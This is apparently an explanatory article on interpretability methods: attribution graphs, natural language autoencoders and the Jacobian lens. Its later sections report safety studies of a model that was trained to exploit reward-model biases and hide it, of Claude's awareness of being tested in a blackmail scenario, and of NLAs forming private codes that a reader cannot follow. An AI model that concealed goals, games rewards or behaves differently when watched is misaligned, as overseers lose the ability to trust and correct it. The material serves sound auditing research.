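Circuit tracing starts by replacing every MLP sublayer with transcoders, while the attention sublayers stay as they are. The result is a replacement model. It is only an approximation, and errors in early layers carry over into later ones. When Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. (They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or was more than 80% sure of.)

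That is too low to explain a particular answer, so the software corrects the replacement on the prompt under study. It runs the original model, measures the difference between each transcoder's output and the real MLP output, and adds that difference back as an error term. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on this prompt, and nobody can interpret the error terms.

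Next, the software freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run. Attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, and normalisation divides an activation by a measure of its size before it enters a sublayer. With both fixed, an early latent can directly affect a later one only through additions and multiplications by constants. An attention head multiplies by a fixed matrix and a fixed attention weight, and the residual stream adds. The transcoders have already replaced the nonlinear MLPs, and any effect that passes through a third latent counts as a separate step.

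The direct effect of a source latent $s$ on a target latent $t$ is therefore a single number, the weight of the edge between them. For transcoders that each cover one layer, it is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; d_s^{\top} J \, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source latent, $d_s$ is its direction, and $e_t$ contains the target's encoder weights. The matrix $J$ sums all the routes from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For a CLT, the formula sums one such term for each layer the source writes to before the target reads.

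Suppose a Texas latent at the token "Dallas" has a strength of 4. At the final token, an attention head puts half of its attention on "Dallas". The head's matrix and the normalisation transform the Texas direction, and the result overlaps by 0.6 with the encoder weights of a "say Austin" latent. This route adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the score of "say Austin". Doubling the Texas latent's strength would double that contribution to 2.4. In the unfrozen model, the stronger latent could also change how much attention "Dallas" receives, so the effect might not double and no single number would describe it.

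The incoming effects add up exactly to the target's score before its threshold is applied. The software can calculate all of them with one backward pass through the model for each target. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), the paper about Anthropic's library, contrasts this with an older method that switched off each active latent in turn. The older method needed a separate run of the model for every latent, which took a lot of computation even for small models.

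The resulting attribution graph has nodes for latents, prompt tokens, error terms and likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and puts them in a matrix $\hat{A}$. The total influence along paths of every length is then

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

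By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues admit the cut-offs are arbitrary. On one prompt, the default left 55 nodes, while a looser setting left 236.

A researcher then groups related latents by hand. In one example, the 18-layer model completed an invented acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated them as one. They tried several automatic ways of grouping latents, but none covered all the groupings they needed.

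The finished graph still describes the replacement model, so researchers test it by steering the original.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. Both branches lead to latents that promote saying "Austin". Another path runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

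The researchers then suppressed groups of latents, and swapped the Texas latents for California latents found with a version of the prompt about Oakland. Outsiders can repeat these tests on Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and colleagues did the swap with the library, and Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia suppressed parts of the graph in a browser (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).

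| Model | Change | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress Dallas | Texas latents weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes; the model names other state capitals | Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital | Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Swap Texas for California | "Sacramento" | Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues |
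| Gemma 2 2B | Swap Texas for California | "Sacramento" becomes the top answer at 30%; "Austin" falls from 44% to 9% | Hanna and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | Suppress Texas | "Albany" | Lin |
| Gemma 2 2B | Suppress "capital" | "Texas" | Lin |

The swap is the most convincing test, because random damage to the model would hardly ever produce an answer as specific as "Sacramento". The result confirms that the Texas latents can determine which state's capital the model names. The suppression tests confirm that the state and the request for a capital are largely separate branches.

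The tests don't show how much of the answer normally comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California ones to ten times their original strength. The experiment therefore shows what the latents can do under such large changes, which may be more than they do in ordinary use. Some apparent confirmations are also automatic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues explain that their procedure holds the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on latents before that layer must match the graph. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

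Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically by removing individual latents and measuring the effects on others. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. They then made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they diverged further with each layer, so short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

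### What Anthropic released

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as mentors. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the hosted version. The release of 29 May 2025 let users draw graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, label and share them, and change latents to test their explanations. Anthropic also included example graphs that nobody had analysed and invited people to look for circuits in them.

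The hosted version initially covered only Gemma 2 2B. Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that a user types a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June. Researchers can also upload graphs they made with other software or for other models.

The library differs from what Anthropic ran on Claude mainly in its transcoders. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, trained on a mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data. The library launched with a separate transcoder for each layer. The Gemma set, from the first Gemma Scope, has about 16,000 latents in each of 26 layers, or roughly 426,000 in total.

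Per-layer transcoders make graphs harder to read because the same concept can reappear in many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues used them to trace the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path contained seven Copenhagen latents in a row. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced them all to latents in the first layer. On another prompt, they compared the two kinds by replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error terms. With 10 million latents each, the CLT scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. Early users of the library should therefore have expected messier graphs than the ones in Anthropic's papers. However, the CLT graph left out a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other, so it is less accurate than the per-layer graph if the original model contains that chain.

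The library's hardware requirements are modest. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B, which a free Google Colab session provides, and up to 40 GB for larger models. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library leaves their decoders on disk and loads them only as needed. This let the developers trace circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source software. They give no running times, but tracing is faster with more memory and slower with longer prompts. The number of active latents grows in proportion to prompt length, and the table of connections between them grows with the square of that number, so users can cap the number of latents.

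The library accepts transcoders from any source but doesn't train them. Hanna and Piotrowski's team trained per-layer transcoders for the Qwen3 models up to 14B. Later documentation for *circuit-tracer* on PyPI also lists a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 up to 27B. The Gemma 3 models need an alternative mode that supports most open models but is slower and uses more memory.

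### Replications and better transcoders

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode, the company Goodfire and the non-profit EleutherAI published a joint post, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that EleutherAI had written its own library for attribution graphs and that Goodfire had built an internal version. Specialist groups could evidently work from the March paper, which included pseudocode and advice on training CLTs. But they didn't rely on the paper alone, since Lin credits Anthropic with spending considerable time helping other organisations implement the method.

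The replications reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas graph again had both a Texas step and shortcuts straight to Austin. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found latents that track where a clause ends. These help the model decide whether "Because the suspect changed the file" is a complete clause or whether "the file" begins the next one. Changing these latents altered how the model continued the sentence. However, according to the joint post, small models often show less exciting behaviour than Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

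Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some latents suited the task, such as those promoting larger numbers when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. These findings differed from an earlier analysis of the same behaviour, probably in part because sparse training favours latents that respond to narrow sets of inputs.

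The comparison of transcoder designs is the most useful part of the post for anyone who wants better graphs. Four teams shared the training and testing, mainly on GPT-2 with 100 million tokens and 260 test prompts. CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders, even with about the same number of parameters, though the difference wasn't dramatic. Skip transcoders, which Google recommends for tracing computations in Gemma 3, reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately but didn't produce significantly better replacement scores on GPT-2. They did somewhat better on Llama 3.2 1B, but still not as well as CLTs. Google's finding that skip transcoders have a lower FVU therefore isn't enough to show that they make better graphs.

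Training a CLT for a small model takes a modest amount of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, or a little over a day on a machine with eight. For Gemma 2 9B with 5 million latents, they estimate 3,844 hours on a single GPU, or 20 days on the eight-GPU machine. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since each latent needs a separate set of decoder weights for every layer it writes to.

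Saving activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model also takes over 130 TB of storage. Developers usually save them so that they can shuffle the tokens before training, and Ameisen and colleagues found that results were significantly worse without shuffling. The joint post reports that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but made little difference to final performance. If that holds for larger models, outsiders can avoid much of the storage by generating activations during training.

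The post came with trained CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, support for them in Anthropic's library, and EleutherAI's training code for people with few GPUs. Other researchers have since extended the method beyond text. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to image-generating models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images and text as input.

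### Missing attention circuits

Because the software freezes attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Sometimes the reason is what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this behavior in much simpler models with older methods.

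The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers had to investigate further to find three latents that seem to mark the correct option. They showed through interventions that these latents were crucial, but their account of how the latents direct the model's attention involved a lot of conjecture.

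Attention is harder to break down than an MLP because it depends on two tokens at once. Leaving normalisation aside, a head scores how much token $i$ should attend to token $j$ by multiplying their activations together through a fixed matrix $W$. If each activation is a sum of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_i^{\top} W x_j = \sum_{s,t} a_s a_t \; d_s^{\top} W d_t$$

In the "Sally" example, one important pair would presumably be "this word is Aunt" at the final token and "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". But with 100 active latents at each token, each head has 10,000 possible pairs for those two tokens alone. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) showed how to explain attention patterns by such interactions and add them to attribution graphs. When the joint post came out a week later, nobody had reproduced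 this on an open-weight model.

Outside researchers got such a tool in 2026. The research group OpenMOSS developed complete replacement models, which replace attention as well as the MLPs. Their attention units, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), appear as extra nodes in the graph, and users can see which pairs of latents made a unit attend from one token to another. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in April that Neuronpedia could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Their example is the Dallas question, which ordinary graphs already handle fairly well, so a multiple-choice question would have been a better test of what the extension adds.

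Another approach is to simplify a model's attention before tracing its circuits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections had no effect. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attention-based effects took 16 times fewer pairs of tokens than in ordinary GPT-2. However, the graphs describe the altered model, and the original may work differently.

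### Error terms, single prompts and analysts' time

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one can't trace it any further. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. Error nodes are a particular problem for safety research, because jailbreaks often use strange text that is rare in transcoders' training data.

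Better transcoders reduce the problem slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder that divides a budget of 360 active latents per token among the layers as needed, instead of giving each layer a fixed share. This raised the average replacement score on 100 prompts by 0.04.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The joint post contrasts graphs of addition, where latents work like entries in a lookup table, with evidence from other research that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Transcoders can split a geometric structure like that into separate latents, and someone looking at a single graph would have no reason to suspect the structure existed.

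Combining graphs is difficult because different latents may do the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress a default "can't answer" response. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher must therefore know to look for the "can't answer" latents missing from the graph, for example by comparing it with a graph for an unfamiliar name.

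All this takes a lot of skilled work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can also mislabel latents. Addition is unusual because they can check a latent against every possible pair of two-digit numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found that many of the labels they had based on example texts were wrong, and they expect labels for vaguer concepts such as refusal to be worse.

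Automation has helped with parts of the job. Neuronpedia's labelling method from June 2025 gives a language model the words that follow a latent's strongest activations. It correctly labelled one latent "say 8" where the older method had produced "citation numbers". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group and label nodes with less human work. But *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit. For safety researchers, the worst constraint is probably that a graph explains the choice of a single token, while modern models can reason in writing for thousands of words before they answer.

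## Tools that turn activations into words

Attribution graphs take hours of skilled work, partly because someone has to figure out what each latent means. In 2026, Anthropic released two tools whose output is in words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to output. Both outputs are much easier to read than a list of latents, but an NLA's fluent text is easy to believe even when it is wrong.

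### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Training an NLA uses three copies of the model under study. The first, the target model, stays frozen and processes ordinary text while the software records its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The second, the activation verbalizer, turns each activation into a text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call an explanation. The third, the activation reconstructor, estimates the original activation from that text alone.

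The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token and a request for a description of a vector. The software replaces the token's embedding with the activation multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer then writes its explanation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It processes the explanation, and a learned linear map converts its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

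The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It equals one minus the FVU that developers report for SAEs, so a perfect NLA would score 1.

Unmodified copies of the target model write nonsense at first, because they were never given a deep-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

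The verbalizer then trains by reinforcement learning. For each activation, it writes several explanations, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the explanations with smaller errors more likely. Suppose four explanations have squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, so training makes the explanation with an error of 0.2 more likely, makes the one with 0.4 less likely, and does not push the other two either way. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from the way it wrote after the warm start. The NLAs for Claude reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

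### Why a high score doesn't make the text true

Suppose the two explanations with an error of 0.3 both describe a text as Korean history, but one also names a king who doesn't appear in it. Training rewards them equally. A false detail can even improve the score by moving the reconstruction closer to the original activation. In one case, the target model had read about Korean historical records, and the explanation cited a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention.

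A verbalizer could also score well by copying the target's input or by inventing a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. Full copying is impossible because explanations are under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. To test for codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. But a rising score doesn't ensure that the text stays readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while FVE went up.

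The team also deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims in a single explanation were true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. The team therefore recommends reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming any conclusion with another method.

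These experiments covered only claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. The claims that matter for safety are about the model's internal reasoning, and there is usually nothing to check them against. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

### What Anthropic found in Claude

Anthropic mainly uses NLAs to look for test awareness. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. If Claude has recognised the scenario as a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in a real case. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test in its reasoning, but the NLA's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

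To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if an automated grader found signs of test awareness in any of the 50 explanations. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never voiced suspicion in those tests. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

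The exact percentages mean little, because checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised them. On the blackmail test, the NLA explanations showed less awareness than Claude's written reasoning. The randomly chosen tokens mostly missed the short passage where Claude voiced its suspicion, and even the explanations for tokens right next to that passage showed no sign of suspicion. A low percentage therefore doesn't rule out awareness.

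The comparisons between conditions are more convincing. Steering Opus 4.6 towards the idea of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations the team tried, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. The NLA clearly tracks something related to test awareness. The team mentions using a probe or asking Claude a follow-up question as alternatives but reports no comparison with either, so it is unknown whether the NLA works better.

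In other cases, independent evidence backed up the NLA's text. When a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

Researchers can also edit an explanation, run both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the resulting activations. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". When the team replaced the rabbit-related words in the explanation with mouse-related ones, steering changed the rhyme about half the time. In another toy case, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made it much more likely to give an odd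 one. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The best test of practical value is the auditing game, in which one Claude model had to discover that another knew it was exploiting flaws in its scoring. NLAs raised the success rate of auditors without access to the training data from under 3% to 12–15%. Anthropic had built the target model for an earlier audit. The target had learned from fake documents about an Oxford study that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. It had then learned to exploit most of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. SAEs revealed individual quirks, for example through a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

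The NLA had help that it wouldn't have in a real audit. The team trained it at a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a latent for reward-model bias. When they instead trained an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model, as in their other experiments, its explanations mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer wouldn't know which layer to choose. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the auditor found. When the auditor could search the pretraining documents, which included the fake study, it did well with search alone, and NLAs added nothing.

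### What Anthropic released

Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for four open-weight models but did not release its NLAs for Claude, so outsiders can't check the 16% and 26% figures or repeat the auditing game on the same target. The open NLAs differ from the Claude NLAs in training data as well as size. During reinforcement learning, half of the open NLAs' activations came from chats, compared with about 5% for the Claude NLAs.

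Neuronpedia hosts the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, a user can make 120 API requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, for a total of 1,920 activations. That is enough to study a few transcripts without owning a GPU.

Each NLA works on only one layer, so studying another layer requires training a new one. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A well-funded university group could afford that once, but probably not for every layer. Using an NLA is also slow, because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

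The released NLAs work on more than the four models they were trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in FVE. Anthropic had noticed this but hadn't studied it carefully. This transfer matters to outside researchers because much alignment research uses open models fine-tuned to keep a secret or misbehave.

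Neuronpedia's developers gave the Gemma verbalizer SAE latents in place of activations, a use Anthropic hadn't planned. The verbalizer sometimes produced reasonable labels, similar to those from the usual method of showing a language model the passages where a latent is most active. The developers don't know why this works and have asked for a proper study.

### Checking the released NLAs

The most detailed outside test, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), appeared in July 2026, two months after the release. It tested whether the reconstruction depends on the specific claims in an explanation. Dingeto, who works at the company StackOne, ran the released Qwen 2.5 7B NLA on web text and picked out 1,517 claims from its explanations. A language model then changed each claim to a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation alone. If the score hardly changed, the reconstruction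 hadn't depended on the claim.

The unedited explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of the edits lowered the score by more than 0.05. Larger changes show what the reconstructor does rely on.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
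| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor needs the explanation's general meaning but very few of its details. Dingeto stresses that 2% is a lower bound, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the true share were four times as large, it would still be under 10%.

Dingeto's probes suggest that most of the details the verbalizer fails to report aren't in the activation. At a single token, the probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. The verbalizer apparently fills the gaps with plausible but invented details. This fits Anthropic's advice to read for themes, and suggests that users should follow it more strictly than "some details may be wrong" implies.

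The audit also shows that such a test can easily mislead. The first language model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. It often also rewrote the surrounding text, which made reconstruction look about seven times more dependent on the claims. A replacement model made valid edits 99% of the time.

Dingeto found private codes, but only in toy models that read stories made from a template. One story put Mia in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Changing the false word "market" lowered the reconstruction score, so the reconstructor was using it. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of them, so they were specific to the original pair. Paraphrasing lowers the released Qwen NLA's score too little for codes to explain much of it, which agrees with what Anthropic found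 for Claude. However, Anthropic expects enough training to produce codes eventually, and the toy models show that they can develop without anyone rewarding them.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model itself so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations. This worked on a 160-million-parameter model, but the effect mostly disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training unless the extra training signal continued. Applying the method to a finished model requires retraining it.

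Dingeto's audit of the Qwen NLA required the weights of both the verbalizer and the reconstructor. With only a paper to work from, an outsider could have trained their own NLA and audited it, but anyone, including Anthropic, could have blamed a poor result on how the outsider trained it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another experiment, which requires a way to train NLAs rather than finished weights. Researchers gave an NLA a warm start on implausible claims, and after reinforcement learning it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. Training also reduced the plausibility of the standard NLA's claims from 21% to 7.6%, while that of the other NLA's claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Two NLAs that make very different claims can score almost the same, which is stronger evidence than the Qwen audit that reconstruction doesn't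 select for truth. The warm start, which consists of Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, therefore has a large influence on what an NLA writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had acknowledged that it introduces unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports a finding by Anurin that did require the released weights. Reconstructors could use explanations written by another model's verbalizer, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equivalent to undoing roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. If an explanation mainly described one model's private reasoning, it should be much less useful for rebuilding another's activations. Anurin concludes that the released NLAs largely summarise the text the target has read.

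Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, needed only the original paper because their argument is philosophical. They distinguish words that identify an activation from words that describe what it does. In their example, an explanation ties an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The apologetic words may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about bad news could be false or absent without affecting the reconstruction score. Researchers could test that claim by changing the activation and watching the model's behaviour, but not by reconstructing the activation.

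They accept that Anthropic had already disclosed most of the weaknesses and had checked its case studies by other means. They mainly object to the advice to treat explanations as hypotheses and verify them. Researchers could investigate language switching by looking for faulty training data, but there may be no independent record of the truth about hidden goals and strategic deception in a real model, which are the cases NLAs are supposed to help with. They similarly argue that test awareness is hard to verify, because an activation that represented artificial-looking prompts, without any belief about being tested, would have responded to Anthropic's manipulations in much the same way.

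This is a good argument against treating NLA text as testimony, but it doesn't show that NLAs are useless for finding hidden goals. An auditor can win Anthropic's game by using an explanation as a lead even when its details are false. Šekrst and Geld would still use NLAs to generate hypotheses. They propose that users label untested claims about a state's purpose as untested, test a sample of them by steering, and publish the error rate for claims that anyone can check. Steering would take fairly little work with a released NLA, since the reconstructor can turn an edited claim into a steering direction.

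*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) is not an outside study, because Marco Bazzani did the work in Anthropic's Fellows programme and Dan Mossing is an Anthropic employee who also co-wrote the original NLA paper. They used the published recipe to train new NLAs on Qwen3-8B and released their own code.

One experiment tested whether an NLA can provide something the model can't say when asked. Qwen3-8B guessed the historical period of a book, the native language of an essayist and the age group of a blogger, either from the text or from NLA explanations of its activations. It did better with the explanations for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions. This is an advantage over asking the model, although the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 could infer the period and the native language much better from the text alone.

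Bazzani and Mossing then gave the verbalizer both activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, and briefly rewarded it for accurate claims at the end of training. These changes improved results on most of their evaluations and substantially reduced false claims. Rewarding accuracy throughout training had worked less well because the explanations became vague. Other developers of NLAs can immediately use this finding about when to reward accuracy.

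Bazzani and Mossing also found that every evaluation improved during the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, explanations became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved maths problems and when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. An outsider who picks the NLA with the highest FVE may therefore pick a worse auditing tool. Explanations also didn't get better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several other tools didn't improve predictions of whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, compared with reading the transcript alone.

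### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens scores every token in the model's vocabulary and lists the highest-scoring ones. It avoids invented sentences because it outputs only this list. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) derive the scores from the model's later layers.

The Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final-layer activation per unit of change in one number at an earlier layer. On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever that prompt happens to require. The team therefore averages it over 1,000 prompts $p$, over every token position $t$, and over the effects at that position and all later ones, $t'$. With $L$ for the final layer, the result is

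$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\text{mean}} \;\; \frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, the software multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

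An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the unembedding directly to $h_\ell$, as if the remaining layers did nothing. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $h_\ell = (2, 0.5)$, and the vocabulary has two words. The unembedding scores "web" by the first number and "spider" by the second. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "web" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0.5, or 82% and 18%. Now suppose the Jacobians from two contexts average to

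$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 1.0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $J_\ell h_\ell = (0.45, 2.2)$, and the J-lens gives "spider" a probability of 85%. The later layers tend to move information from the first number to the second, and only the J-lens accounts for that.

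*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, words such as "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, then words for body parts replaced it at the top. This is a single example, but anyone with the method and an open model can repeat it.

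Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on Claude in much the same way as NLAs. During safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words sometimes exposed malicious behaviour that Claude had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to satisfy flawed reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The team also swapped directions to test whether Claude used them. *J-Space* reports that replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across a larger set of questions, swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

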